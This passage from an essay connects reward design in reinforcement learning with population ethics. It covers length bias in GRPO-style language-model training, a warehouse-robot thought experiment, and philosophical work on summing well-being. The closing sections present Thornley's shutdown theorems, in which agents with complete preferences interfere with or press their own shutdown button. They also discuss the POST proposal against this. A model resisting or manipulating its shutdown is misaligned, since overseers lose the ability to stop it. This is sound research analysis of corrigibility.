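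Kostrikov and colleagues propose learning the value of the time after an episode from demonstrations, instead of setting it to zero. Their discriminator scores the state after the end like any other state. In effect, this credits the agent for unused steps without the designer having to guess their value. Jena and colleagues object that the method gives all endings the same value, whether the agent has reached its goal or ruined its chances. In their version of the method, the agent chose the red door only 26% of the time.

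Their own solution is the reward in the last row, log D − log(1 − D), which is positive when a step looks more like the expert's than the agent's and negative otherwise. It did best in all three worlds. But Kostrikov and colleagues had already warned that early in training, when the discriminator can easily tell the agent from the expert, this formula makes nearly all rewards negative, and the agent often learns to end the episode early before it has learned to imitate. They were concerned with tasks in which the agent has to keep going, such as hopping. Jena and colleagues tested tasks in which it has to finish, where an early incentive to end the episode does less harm. Neither result shows which reward is safest in general.

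The bias can differ between implementations of the same algorithm. In *DERAIL*, Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020) built two small test worlds in which an agent can either move back and forth until time runs out or leave early. Each step gives a reward of +1 in one world and −1 in the other. Of the three implementations of GAIL they ran, two prolonged the episode in both worlds, matching the expert in the first and doing worse than random behaviour in the second. The third left early in both. Someone who tested in only one world could have mistaken the bias for successful learning.

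### Dividing by the length of an answer

Averaging has been tried on the largest scale in language models. These models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so each token is a step and a complete answer is an episode. Developers often train them on mathematics problems, where a program can check the final answer and award 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the method behind the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, has the model write several answers to the same question. It subtracts the group's mean reward from the reward for each answer and divides by the spread of the rewards. It then makes the tokens of answers with a positive result more likely and those of answers with a negative result less likely. The formula averages over the tokens in each answer, so it also divides by the answer's length, L. The spread is the same for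 the whole group and can be left out of comparisons within it. The push on each token is then proportional to

(reward − group mean)/L

Training gives every token in an answer the same weight, and an answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. Training therefore acts as if this fraction were the whole answer's score. If half of the group's answers are correct, the scores are as follows.

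| | 100 tokens | 400 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | +0.005 | +0.00125 |
| Wrong answer | −0.005 | −0.00125 |

A correct answer scores higher when it is shorter, and a wrong answer scores higher when it is longer. Three hundred more tokens reduce the penalty for a wrong answer by three quarters, even if they do nothing to solve the problem. The averaging robot likewise stopped after good deliveries and kept going after a bad start.

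Padding a wrong answer raises its score because the method subtracts the mean reward before dividing by length. The subtraction makes the wrong answer's score negative, and dividing by a greater length brings it closer to 0. Without the subtraction, every wrong answer would score 0 and padding it would gain nothing.

When the only rewards are 1 and 0, no wrong answer can outrank a correct one, because correct answers always score above zero and wrong ones below it. With more reward levels, a wrong answer can outrank a correct one. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and proper formatting earns another 0.5. In a group of eight, one answer is correct and properly formatted, three are wrong but properly formatted, and four earn nothing. The group mean is 0.375, so the correct answer is 1.125 above the mean and the three formatted wrong answers are 0.125 above it. If the correct answer is more than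 nine times as long as one of those three, the wrong answer gets the higher length-averaged score. This comes closer to a sadistic verdict because a shorter, worse answer outranks a longer, better one, although the wrong answer's tokens are not bad steps in themselves.

### Tests of the correction

DeepSeek's developers noticed that their model's answers kept growing during training, and many people took this as a sign that the model was learning to reason at greater length. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, suggested that dividing by length was partly responsible for the growth. Their corrected method, Dr. GRPO, divides by a constant, such as the maximum number of tokens allowed, instead of by each answer's length. It also no longer divides by the spread of the rewards.

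The researchers trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on competition mathematics problems with both GRPO and Dr. GRPO, and tested it on five sets of mathematics questions. Under both methods, answers became longer as the model improved. When the improvement slowed, answers kept growing under GRPO, while Dr. GRPO limited the growth. On the test questions, Dr. GRPO produced substantially shorter wrong answers without a loss of accuracy. A larger, 7-billion-parameter model, trained with Dr. GRPO for 27 hours on eight graphics processors, solved 43.3% of the problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, a record for its size at the time.

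The wrong answers were shorter, as the arithmetic predicts. But Liu, Chen and colleagues removed two divisions at once, so their comparison does not isolate the effect of length averaging. It also leaves part of the growth in answer length unexplained, since answers grew under the corrected method too.

The same fault as in GRPO appeared in code for Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older and widely used method. PPO's published formula does not divide by length, but Liu, Chen and colleagues checked five popular open-source versions for language models and found that all five did. They suspect that programmers carried the habit over from an earlier stage of training, where every piece of text has the same length and the division makes no difference. Dividing by length, like adding a step cost, is harmless when lengths are fixed but can change the ranking once the agent controls the length.

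Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) reach a similar diagnosis in *RL in Name Only?*. They derive the same weight, an answer's advantage over the group divided by its length, and argue that answers grow mainly because training spreads one final reward evenly over all the tokens, whether or not they helped. In their experiments, a simpler method that imitates the model's own correct answers and discourages its wrong ones did about as well as GRPO. They regard the length penalties that other researchers had added to counter the growth as treating a symptom. Such a penalty would add a step cost to an average, giving the model both rules' incentives to stop early.

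Other tests suggest that dividing by length affects accuracy less than it affects answer length. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) compared training on correct answers alone with training on wrong answers alone. The bias should be strongest here, since nothing offsets the pull towards short answers in the first case or long answers in the second. The researchers repeated the comparison with the corrected method, and the performance trends stayed the same.

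Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* that the usual mixture of correct and wrong answers weakens the bias further. In a group of eight with two correct answers, each correct answer is 0.75 above the mean and each wrong one is 0.25 below it, so the correct answers total +1.5 and the wrong ones −1.5. The pull towards short correct answers and the pull towards long wrong ones roughly offset each other. Liu, Yin and colleagues call the bias's effect in GRPO "not very significant", but they inferred this from the formula and did not measure it separately.

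They find a larger effect in Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), a later method that treats each answer as a unit. GSPO divides an answer's probability under the updated model by its probability under the old model, then takes the Lth root of this ratio, where L is the answer's length. Differentiating the Lth root produces a factor of 1/L, which brings back the division by length. GRPO and GSPO also both ignore updates that would change the model too much at once, but GRPO ignores single tokens and GSPO ignores entire answers, so GSPO discards far more text. With a common setting, it discards more wrong answers than correct ones. The remaining updates come mostly from correct answers, which score higher when they are short.

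Liu, Yin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that handles images and text, with each method and kept all other settings the same. Its answers grew longer under GRPO and shrank steadily under GSPO. When they added harder mathematics problems to the training data, answers grew under GSPO as well. Dividing by length is therefore only one influence on answer length, and a model can still learn to write long answers when correct answers require them.

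Their correction multiplies each answer's contribution by its length, which cancels the 1/L. Compared with GSPO, it raised accuracy on the 2024 competition problems by up to 2.9% for a model with 7 billion parameters and by up to 6.9% for one with 30 billion. On a test of mathematics with images, the gain was at most 0.5%. The correction also made answers longer, whereas Dr. GRPO had made wrong answers shorter. Both effects fit the explanation that averaging favors longer wrong answers and shorter correct ones, so whether removing it lengthens or shortens answers depends on which kind dominates the training.

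Liu, Yin and colleagues also used a step cost with an upper limit. The image-and-text model could write up to 4,096 tokens per answer. The first 3,584 carried no penalty, and after that the penalty grew with each token to a maximum of 0.3. A correct answer was worth 1, so even one that used all 4,096 tokens scored higher than a wrong answer. But the penalty could still favour giving up when the model had no chance of a correct answer without the extra tokens and less than a 30% chance using all of them. It would then do better to stop before the penalty began. The wolf faced the same trade-off, but its time penalty had no upper limit.

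None of this shows that a language model wants its answers to have a high average. The division happens in the training program, and the model does not need to represent it. If training has suppressed short wrong answers more than long ones, the model may have acquired a habit of writing long answers to difficult problems. It would keep that habit even where length brought no advantage.

### A choice that none of these systems faced

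A direct test for a sadistic verdict would give an agent the warehouse robot's choice between crashing and tidying, with no way to stop first. None of these systems faced that choice. The wolf had no good steps to give up unless it caught a sheep. The driving comparison was between a crash after a profitable trip and no trip. In the grid worlds with several exits, the rewards did not mark the wrong exit as harmful. A language model that pads a wrong answer is not choosing between two endings of this kind.

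Such an experiment could use the robot example and increase the number of tidying jobs. An agent that follows its score should switch to crashing at thirteen jobs with a step cost of 2, and at four under averaging. Making the earlier deliveries much less valuable should change only the averaging agent's choice.

The experimenters could train the agent on some numbers of jobs and then test it on others. An agent that had merely learned to crash would crash however few jobs remained, so a switch at the predicted number in untrained cases would be much better evidence that its choices follow the rule. They would also have to train it long enough, since the wolf's designers might have drawn the wrong conclusion if they had stopped after 20,000 rounds.

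## Whether an objection about people carries over to time-steps

If an agent did switch from tidying to crashing at the predicted number of jobs, it would be doing what its score rewards, but that doesn't settle whether the score is at fault. Arrhenius's objection concerns creating people who suffer, and a robot doesn't create anyone by driving into a shelf. What is wrong with preferring the crash therefore depends on what the values −10 and +1 measure. They could measure how the robot's actions affect other people, how well things go for the robot itself, or only how strongly a designer wants to encourage or discourage some behaviour.

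### Harm and benefit to others

Suppose each of the ten deliveries benefits a different customer by 8, each of the twenty tidying jobs benefits a different member of staff by 1, and the crash hurts one other person by 10. A bad step then makes somebody worse off, and preferring it is a moral fault. If the robot cannot understand what it is doing, the fault lies with whoever chose its scoring rule.

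The objection is stronger here than in population ethics. If we add Arrhenius's unhappy people instead of the mildly happy ones, the mildly happy ones never exist, and some philosophers deny that this is worse for them. They hold that one outcome can be better for a person than another only if the person exists in both, a view Nebel (2019) calls noncomparativism in *An Intrapersonal Addition Paradox*. The warehouse staff exist whichever ending the robot chooses. Crashing instead of tidying is worse for everyone the choice affects, because twenty staff miss out on a benefit, one person gets hurt and nobody gains.

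Averaging over these people instead of over steps would give the right answer. There are 31 of them in both cases, so the average benefit is 2.26 with the crash and 3.23 with the tidying. The steps only mark when each benefit arrives, and a benefit matters no less to the person who receives it if the robot needed another step to provide it. The robot's time may have a better use, though, as it does when episodes repeat.

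The total rule has moral critics too. Under it, hurting one person by 10 to give eleven others a benefit of 1 each counts as better than doing nothing, which many people would consider wrong. But a sadistic verdict doesn't involve even this trade, because the ending ranked higher benefits nobody.

### A training signal

A designer may have chosen the values only for their effect on learning, as with a penalty of −1 for each step in a maze. A bad step is then one that the designer wants the agent to take less often, and nothing bad has to happen during it. Preferring the crash is neither cruel nor imprudent in itself, but it is a design fault if the designer would have preferred the tidying. Someone simulating crashes to collect data might be happy with the robot's choice. The designer can check for a fault by ranking a few complete episodes by hand and comparing the result with the scores.

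On this reading, there may be no fact about whether a verdict is sadistic, because that depends on a line between good steps and bad ones. In *The Sum of Well-Being*, Nebel (2023) illustrates the problem with temperature. The temperatures of two objects at 2 °C don't meaningfully add up to 4 °C, because 0 °C is only the freezing point of water. Sums make sense for quantities like mass, which have a natural zero. Rewards chosen for their effect on training are at best like degrees Celsius, so when episodes differ in length, their ranking by total reward depends on where the designer set the zero.

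Many real rewards mix these readings. Farrahi and Mahmood subtracted 500 from the reward each time Hopper fell. This penalty steered the training and also represented the damage a fall would do to a physical robot. A design fault in a reward can become a moral fault if engineers use the reward to train a machine that will work among people.

### The agent's own welfare

The values could also measure how well each step goes for the agent. A bad step would then be like a day that goes badly for a person. Someone who has had ten excellent days might have to choose between one day of agony and twenty mildly pleasant days. If she prefers the agony for her own sake, she seems to be making a prudential mistake, or one about what is good for her. The excellent days were just as good whichever ending she picks, and the agony gains her nothing.

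This argument assumes that the value of her life depends on its days in a fairly simple way. If the value of a life isn't the sum of the values of its days, a good day could make the life worse and a bad day could make it better.

### Whether a life is the sum of its moments

Velleman's *Well-Being and Time* (1991) compares two lives. One starts with a deprived childhood and years of struggle and ends with success and a peaceful retirement. The other starts with a blissful childhood and early triumphs and ends in misery. Each moment of one life matches an equally good moment of the other, so the sums are equal. Velleman thinks most people would still prefer the life that improves. He claims only that their judgment is reasonable, not that it is right, but anyone who simply adds up moments has to reject it from the start.

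Defenders of adding can reply that people tacitly assume the highs and lows of adulthood are more intense than those of childhood, so that the sums aren't equal. Velleman doubts this. He says that people asked for a reason would answer that a life that gets better is better than one that gets worse.

He also points out that, if well-being added up, a happy childhood would offset later misfortune. Likewise, after the robot's ten deliveries, it would take eight crashes to bring its total back to zero. But people reading a biography don't think of the subject's happy childhood as a surplus that later misfortune must first use up.

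Velleman holds that later events matter because they change the meaning of earlier ones. He imagines a politician whose years of toil end either in an election victory or in a lottery win and early retirement. Even if he is equally well off at every moment in both cases, the victory makes his struggles a good investment, while the lottery win makes them superfluous. Velleman concludes that we cannot calculate the value of a life from the amounts of well-being in it, even if we account for their order.

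This counts against all three scoring rules and gives averaging no special support, because each rule gives the improving life and the declining one the same score. Velleman does allow that a person may reasonably be willing to die despite the prospect of a few more good weeks, much as the robot stops before it tidies. He compares deciding when to die to deciding how to end a story. A person might even reasonably prefer a painful last day to twenty pleasant ones if she finishes her life's work on that day. But her reason would be what she achieves, whereas averaging favours the robot's crash only because it is over quickly.

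*Aggregation Within Lives* (Temkin, 2008) criticises the additive view of self-interest, which Temkin associates with Henry Sidgwick. Opponents of adding welfare across people, such as John Rawls and Robert Nozick, stressed that people are separate individuals. Temkin suggests that their influence led many philosophers to leave adding within a life unchallenged. He thinks it is often deeply implausible there too, and discusses a single-life version of the repugnant conclusion that J. M. E. McTaggart considered in the 1920s. If a life's value is the sum of the value of its moments, then for any long and wonderful life there is a far longer life that is better, though barely worth living at any moment.

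Adding up value therefore has a real drawback within a life as well as across lives. But someone who is moved by McTaggart's case doesn't have to accept the sadistic verdict, because she can hold that no number of tidying jobs would be as good as ten deliveries and still rank the tidying above the crash.

### What it takes for well-being to add up

In his 2023 paper, Nebel asks what would have to be true for well-being to be something we can add. He starts from the way we measure length. If we lay two rods end to end, the length of the result is the sum of their lengths. The corresponding operation for well-being joins one segment of a life to another. Write a ○ b for a segment that begins with something as good as a and continues with something as good as b, and write a ≽ b if a is at least as good for a person as b. We can then assign numbers to segments, so that better segments get higher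 numbers and the number for a ○ b is the sum of the numbers for a and b, if and only if five conditions hold:

- Transitivity: if a ≽ b and b ≽ c, then a ≽ c.
- Completeness: for any two segments, a ≽ b or b ≽ a.
- Weak associativity: a ○ (b ○ c) is exactly as good as (a ○ b) ○ c.
- Independence: a ≽ b if and only if a ○ c ≽ b ○ c, and if and only if c ○ a ≽ c ○ b.
- The Archimedean condition: if a is better than b, then for any c and d there is some number n such that n copies of a followed by c are at least as good as n copies of b followed by d.

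Nebel accepts transitivity, completeness and weak associativity, though he grants that completeness is controversial. He has more doubts about the other two conditions. Independence makes the order of segments irrelevant, so it conflicts with Velleman's examples. It also conflicts with views on which the value of extending a life depends on how good the life has been on average so far. The averaging rule is one of these views, which is why the averaging robot's choice could change if it lost the log of its deliveries.

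The Archimedean condition leads to McTaggart's conclusion, but dropping it and keeping the other conditions has an awkward result. Suppose that ten deliveries are better than any number of tidying jobs. If a thousand jobs were at least as good as one delivery, then by independence ten thousand jobs would be at least as good as ten deliveries, contrary to the supposition. So a single delivery must also be better than any number of jobs. If we divide the deliveries into shorter and shorter moments, the same argument shows that each moment is better than any number of jobs. Nebel finds this implausible, which gives a defender of adding some reason to accept McTaggart's conclusion instead.

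The critical-level rule meets all five conditions, because its scores add up from one segment to the next. But under Nebel's method, a segment has zero well-being if joining it to any other segment makes that other segment neither better nor worse. When c is 2, a step worth +2 meets this definition under the rule. If the rule correctly measured what is good for the agent, the true zero would be at +2, and a tidying job at +1 would be a bad step. So if the job is good for the agent, the rule mismeasures it. A positive critical level therefore does not belong in a measure of how well an episode goes for a single agent, whatever its merits for populations.

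Nebel doesn't decide whether well-being is additive. He also sees no clear reason why adding across people should depend on adding within a life. Someone could accept the total rule for populations and reject it for the steps of an episode.

### One person's chances of existing

Nebel's 2019 paper connects what is good for one person with what is good for a population. It is about a person's chances of existing, not the stretches of time within a life. In its example, a couple about to conceive a child, Sally, has three options.

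| Option | State 1 (probability p) | State 2 (probability 1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| A | Wonderful life | Never exists |
| A+ | Even better life | Life worth living, but worse than under Z |
| Z | Mediocre life | Mediocre life |

A+ seems better for Sally than A, because she is better off in the state where she would have existed anyway and gets a life worth living in the other. Nebel calls the general form of this claim the probable addition principle. If p is tiny, Z also seems better for her than A+, because accepting a nearly certain worse life for a minute chance of a wonderful one would be reckless. It follows that Z, a guaranteed mediocre life, is better for her than A, a small enough chance of a wonderful life.

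Nebel doesn't find this repugnant, but he argues that it leads to the repugnant conclusion. Suppose a guaranteed mediocre life is better than a one-in-three chance of a wonderful one. Bob, Cat and Dan could all have mediocre lives, or one of them, chosen at random, could have a wonderful life while the other two never exist. The guarantee is better for each of them, so it should be better overall. But it replaces one wonderful life with three mediocre ones, and a smaller chance would mean many more mediocre lives. Nebel is unwilling to accept the repugnant conclusion or give up any premise, so he regards the argument as a paradox.

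An objection can evidently lose force when it is applied to one person instead of many. The objection to the sadistic conclusion doesn't seem to, because pointless agony is worse than mild pleasure for a single person too.

According to Nebel, a critical level for one person would make some lives worth living but still worse for that person than never existing. He calls this "dubiously coherent" because it is unclear in what sense such a life would have positive value. A similar doubt arises about a step that is supposedly good for an agent but makes every episode worse for the agent.

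The counterpart of averaging divides Sally's expected well-being by the probability that she exists. Suppose one option gives her a 10% chance of a life at −100 and a 90% chance of never existing. Another gives her a 10% chance of a life at −110 and a 90% chance of a life at −98. Given that she exists, her expected well-being is −100 under the first option and −99.2 under the second, so this view ranks certain misery above a small risk of it. Nebel calls the result absurd. The case has the same structure as the jammed robot's choice, where twenty more bad steps improved the average.

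Restricting the view to cases where expected well-being isn't negative removes that result, but Nebel finds a problem even when every life is good. Suppose there are two possible people and four equally likely states. Under the first option, exactly one person exists in each state, and each person has well-being 19 in one state and 1 in another, for an average of 10. Under the second, each person exists alone at 20 in one state, and both exist at 2 in the remaining two states, so each averages 24/3, or 8, over the three states in which they exist. On this view, the first option is better for both people. But in every state, whoever exists under the first option would have been better off under the second.

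The probable addition principle is the weakest premise of Nebel's argument, as he says himself. Francis (2023), in *Intrapersonal Arguments for the Repugnant Conclusion*, gives an example that casts doubt on it. Under the first option, a person almost certainly won't exist, but if she does, she will almost certainly have 101 good years, with a very small chance of a slightly bad life instead. Under the second, she has 101 good years in both of the states where she would have existed under the first, and one good year in the state where she wouldn't have. Francis says it isn't crazy to think that the second option makes her prospects worse, because her life, if she exists, goes from almost certainly excellent to almost certainly mediocre. A defender of averaging could give the same reason for not adding tidying jobs to ten excellent deliveries.

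Francis then derives the repugnant conclusion from a principle that is harder to deny. A prospect that guarantees a person a good life if she exists is better for her than one that guarantees her a bad life if she exists. The counterpart for steps is that an episode made up only of good steps is better than one made up only of bad steps. Averaging satisfies this principle, but the critical-level rule violates it by ranking a single step at −10 above thirteen steps at +1. The principle doesn't cover episodes with a good opening and a bad ending, which is where averaging goes wrong.

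### Temporal monotonicity

Psychologists have studied a simpler principle that does cover endings. *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993) calls it temporal monotonicity. Under this principle, adding painful moments to the end of an episode can only make it worse, and adding pleasant moments must make it better.

A rule that satisfies this principle can't give a sadistic verdict, because it must rank an opening followed by good steps above the opening alone, and the opening alone above the same opening followed by bad steps. The total rule satisfies the principle. The critical-level rule violates only the part about pleasure, since good steps worth less than c lower the score. Averaging violates the part about pleasure when the opening is good and the part about pain when the opening is bad.

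Violating the principle doesn't always produce a sadistic verdict. With a critical level of 1.5, tidying already ranked below stopping, but the crash still came last. Velleman would reject the principle for human lives, because he thinks a few more good weeks can spoil the ending of a life story. But his objection gives no reason to reject it for a short experience without a story.

### More pain with a milder end

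Kahneman and colleagues tested whether people's preferences follow the principle that extra pain makes an episode worse. In one trial, 32 male students held one hand in water at 14 °C for 60 seconds. In another, they held the other hand in water at 14 °C for 60 seconds, then kept it there for 30 more while the water warmed to about 15 °C. Most found the last part less painful, though still unpleasant. When the experimenter asked which trial they would repeat, 22 of the 32 chose the longer one.

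The students had used a dial to rate their discomfort from 0 to 14. It stood at about 8.4 after 60 seconds in both trials and fell by 2.65 on average as the water warmed. Of the 21 students whose discomfort fell by at least two points, 17 chose the longer trial. Of the other 11, six chose the shorter trial and five chose the longer one.

The researchers repeated the experiment without the dial, in case it had drawn attention to particular moments, and 24 of 37 participants chose the longer trial. That result would narrowly miss the usual threshold for statistical significance on its own, but chance would rarely produce the combined figure of 46 out of 69. The same research group ran both experiments.

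The researchers think that people judge a painful episode mainly by its worst moment and its last one, and largely neglect how long it lasted. In an earlier study, participants read discomfort ratings that someone had supposedly given every five minutes. They judged the series 2, 5, 8, 4 much less unpleasant than 2, 5, 8, although it adds five more minutes of discomfort. Adding the 4 lowers the plain average only from 5 to 4.75, but lowers the average of the worst and last ratings from 8 to 6. Across the episodes in that study, the worst and last ratings together explained 94% of the variation in people's judgments, and duration explained only 3% more.

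Kahneman and colleagues call the preference for the longer trial a mistake. None of the students mentioned any advantage that made the extra pain worthwhile, and one remarked that his choice didn't seem to make much sense. The researchers also doubt that anyone would have kept a hand in the water after 60 seconds if offered a dry towel instead. They didn't test this, but if they are right, the students preferred more pain only when they looked back on two finished episodes. They would then differ from an averaging agent like the jammed robot, which can stop at any time but continues because more bad steps raise its average.

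### Lives with added years

Diener, Wirtz and Oishi (2001), in *End Effects of Rated Life Quality*, found a similar pattern in three studies where people rated descriptions of whole lives. Participants rated a wonderful life that ended abruptly above one that continued for some mildly pleasant years. The researchers call this the James Dean effect, after the film star who died at 24. Participants also rated a terrible life higher if it continued for some moderately bad years than if it ended abruptly. The researchers call this the Alexander Solzhenitsyn effect, after the Russian writer who survived the Soviet labour camps.

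Averaging predicts both effects. The wonderful life resembles the robot that stops before tidying, and the terrible life resembles the jammed robot that limps to its charger. But averaging can't explain why the effects on participants' ratings were weaker when Diener and colleagues put the moderate years in the middle of the life instead of at the end, because the order of the years doesn't change their average.

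People who weight endings heavily would probably not prefer the robot's crash. If an episode's rating gives equal weight to its average and the value of its final step, the crash gets (6.36 − 10)/2, or −1.82, and the tidying gets (3.33 + 1)/2, or 2.17. The crash comes out ahead only if the final step's weight is below about 22%. This calculation is only an illustration, because neither study is known to have tested a sadistic comparison. Both of the cold-water trials were painful, and the effects that Diener and colleagues named concern good years added to a good life and bad years added to a bad one. A direct test would ask people to compare two wonderful lives, one ending with a terrible year and the other with many mildly pleasant years.

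The ratings may also reflect how good a story each life makes more than the person's well-being. In *Posthumous events affect rated quality and happiness of lives*, Rozin and Stellar (2009) had 68 students rate eighteen short life histories, including some in which events after the person's death reversed how the life had ended. Events after death aren't part of any moment of the life, so any effect they have on the ratings can't come from adding or averaging its moments. Velleman distinguishes how good a story a life makes from how good the life is. A short life with a brilliant ending may get high ratings because it makes a better story.

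### Agents without a life story

Velleman's argument applies only to beings who can care about their lives as a whole. He assumes that a cow cannot think of itself as lasting through time, so it cannot care which sequence of moments it has. He also holds that nothing can be good in itself for a creature that is incapable of caring about it. He concludes that a cow can be well or badly off at a particular moment, but that its good and bad moments don't combine into any total, not even zero.

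If an artificial agent had welfare but no conception of its own future, the same reasoning would apply to it, and none of the three rules would measure how good an episode was for the agent. Stopping before the tidying would not harm the agent, just as Velleman thinks an early death does not harm a cow. The crash would still be bad for the agent while it lasted, and neither the deliveries before it nor the time it saved could make up for that.

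## Rules that avoid the verdict and what they cost

The total rule is the simplest way to avoid a sadistic verdict, because good steps always raise a total and bad steps always lower it. Its drawback is that enough slightly good steps can outweigh any number of excellent ones. Ten deliveries at +8 total 80, while 1,000 steps at +0.1 total 100, so the rule ranks the 1,000 steps higher. This is the counterpart of the repugnant conclusion.

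An agent that follows the total rule therefore has a reason to prolong an episode whenever it can find something slightly useful to do. If the robot had 1,000 labels to straighten after its deliveries, each worth +0.1, it would do any damage less bad than −100 to keep the staff from switching it off before it straightened them. Thornley describes a mirror image of the repugnant conclusion for bad lives, which also applies to steps, since the total rule ranks ten steps at −10 above 1,001 steps at −0.1.

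Long runs also magnify any mistake about where zero lies. If the designer has set every value 0.2 too high, the 1,000 steps truly total −100 instead of 100, while the ten deliveries still total 78. A time limit helps with both problems. If no episode can last longer than 330 steps, ten deliveries outrank any run of steps worth less than about 0.24 each.

### Giving extra steps less weight

Ng's theory is a compromise between the total rule and averaging. It multiplies the average by

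f(n) = 1 + k + k² + … + kⁿ⁻¹

where n is the size of the population and k is a number between 0 and 1. In Arrhenius's example, k is 0.9, and adding one person at −1 ranks above adding two people at +1.

With k at 0.9, the robot's endings rank in the same order, with stopping at 52.1, crashing at 43.7 and tidying at 31.9. Raising k to 0.99 brings the theory closer to the total rule and puts tidying first, at 86.8 against 66.6 for the crash. But f(n) never exceeds 1/(1 − k), and once an episode is long enough to bring f(n) near that limit, further steps affect the score almost entirely through the average. After 1,000 deliveries, even with k at 0.99, the crash ranks above the twenty tidying jobs, at 798.2 against 786.2.

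Arrhenius also examines a theory by Theodore Sider that reduces the weight of individual lives instead. Applied to steps, it sorts the good steps from best to worst and the bad steps from worst to least bad. In each list the first step counts in full, the second counts k times its value, the third k² times, and so on. Adding good steps always raises the score and adding bad steps lowers it, so the theory never gives a sadistic verdict. With k at 0.9, tidying scores 55.2, stopping 52.1 and crashing 42.1. The theory also avoids the repugnant conclusion, since 1,000 steps at +0.1 score less than 1 in total.

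However, the theory can rank a lower total above a higher one over the same number of steps. Two steps at +8 total 16 and score 8 + 7.2, or 15.2, while one at +10 and one at +5.9 total only 15.9 but score 15.31. Sider himself did not advocate the theory, because it has extreme implications for distributive justice. This objection is weaker for the steps of a single agent, since nobody suffers an injustice when one step goes better than another.

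Its treatment of repeated harm is more troubling for a robot that works among people, because an eleventh crash would lower the score by only 3.5. Arrhenius credits Krister Bykvist with a related objection, that in a world full of miserable people, adding one barely happy life and one more miserable life would count as an improvement. If the robot had spent twenty steps jammed at −5, a twenty-first would lower the score by only 0.6, while its first good step would count in full. The robot would therefore accept another jammed step to gain a single step at +1.

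### Where the rules agree

The total, averaging and critical-level rules always rank trajectories of equal length the same way. Ng's theory does too, because it multiplies both averages by the same f(n). An opening followed by some number of bad steps always has a lower total than the same opening followed by the same number of good steps, so none of these four rules can give a sadistic verdict unless the two endings differ in length.

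A designer might try to exploit this by padding every episode to H steps. Filling the unused steps with zeros gives the total rule, and filling them with c gives the critical-level rule, as before. Filling them with the trajectory's own average gives averaging, because every trajectory then scores H times its average. The designer still has to choose among the three rules when deciding what value to give the unused steps.

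Keeping the robot at work for all thirty steps solves the problem. If it hit the shelf and still had to do nineteen tidying jobs, its total would be 89 instead of 100, and all three rules would favour tidying without the crash. But the robot would have to keep working even when it had nothing useful left to do, and the guarantee would no longer hold if somebody switched it off early.

POST takes the remaining option, which is to let lengths vary and give up comparing trajectories of different lengths. Thornley notes that Ralf Bader has proposed a similar view, on which two populations are comparable only if they have the same number of people.

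### Why complete rankings lead to interference

Thornley arrived at POST through theorems about shutdown, not through population ethics. The first concerns an agent that can press its own shutdown button, leave it alone or try to prevent anyone from pressing it. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* lists six assumptions behind it:

- The agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available.
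- Its preferences are transitive.
- It prefers a higher chance of an outcome that it prefers.
- It doesn't mind shifts of probability between outcomes to which it is indifferent.
- It plans by predicting what it would choose later.
- It doesn't care, for its own sake, whether it has tampered with the button.

An agent that meets these conditions will try to stop the button from being pressed if it prefers the outcome it expects without a press, and will press the button itself if it prefers the outcome it expects after one.

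Suppose the staff have an even chance of switching the robot off just before it tidies. Under the total rule, the robot expects 90. If it could cut that chance to one in ten without any loss, it would expect 98, so it would interfere. Under the critical-level rule, with c at 2, it expects 60 if it presses the button and 50 if it doesn't, so it presses it.

A robot with no preference between stopping and tidying would do neither. A further theorem shows that this is rare among agents with complete preferences, meaning agents whose lack of preference between two options disappears once one improves slightly. If the tidying were worth exactly nothing, the total-rule robot would be indifferent, but a single job worth +0.01 would make it interfere.

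*Revisiting the shutdown problem* objects that these results leave out what an agent can learn from being asked to stop. A request may be evidence that carrying on would end badly, and an agent that cares what people want may dislike ignoring it. The objection is fair for agents that understand requests and care about them, but it doesn't apply to the warehouse robot, whose score depends on deliveries, jobs and collisions, not on whether anyone has asked it to stop.

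POST gives up completeness instead. Thornley illustrates incomplete preferences with someone who might choose at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and also between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, yet always take the chocolate chips over plain mint. Most people would prefer the mint to the pistachio if it were improved enough. But an agent that satisfies POST never prefers a trajectory to one of a different length, however much the first is improved.

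### What a POST robot would do

Under Thornley's definition, an agent prefers one option to another if it always chooses the first, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random. The robot's trajectory lasts 10 steps if it stops, 11 if it crashes into the shelf and 30 if it tidies. If it knows these lengths in advance, it has no preference among the three, so it chooses at random and sometimes crashes.

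POST therefore avoids the sadistic verdict but does not keep the robot from the harm. In this case it does worse than averaging or the critical-level rule, under which the robot would have stopped. Even a crash step at −1,000 would not change this, because the lengths would stay the same.

The robot would not choose the crash if it had a harmless option of the right length. If it could do one tidying job and then stop, it would have an 11-step trajectory with a total of 81. It prefers this to the crash, which has a total of 70, and Thornley assumes that an agent never chooses an option when it prefers another available one. A robot that can stop after any job always has such an alternative.

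The definition of length matters too. For Thornley, a trajectory ends when the agent receives a shutdown signal, not when something disables it. If the crash broke the robot's wheels but the staff sent the signal after step 30 in either case, both trajectories would have 30 steps, and the robot would prefer the tidying, 100 to 70.

Thornley's main answer is that capable agents in the real world will never know these lengths for certain. No evidence could change the mind of an agent that gave some length a probability of zero, so a competent agent will treat every length as possible under every option. It then chooses between gambles over the same set of possible lengths.

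Suppose the staff usually switch the robot off after a crash and usually let it finish if it tidies:

| | Switched off after 11 steps | Switched off after 30 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Crash, then tidy if still on | 70 (95% likely) | 89 (5% likely) |
| Tidy | 81 (5% likely) | 100 (95% likely) |

Averaging still favours the crash, with an expected score of 6.19 against 3.53, and so does the critical-level rule, with 47.05 against 40.95. The POST robot tidies instead. Thornley derives this from the principle that an agent won't give something up to make one outcome more likely if it has no preference among the possible outcomes. For example, if a shop picks your ice cream by spinning a wheel and you have no preference among the flavours, you won't bribe the server to favour one. The robot has no preference about the length of the run, and crashing would leave it 11 worse off whether the run ends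 early or late, while only making an early end more likely.

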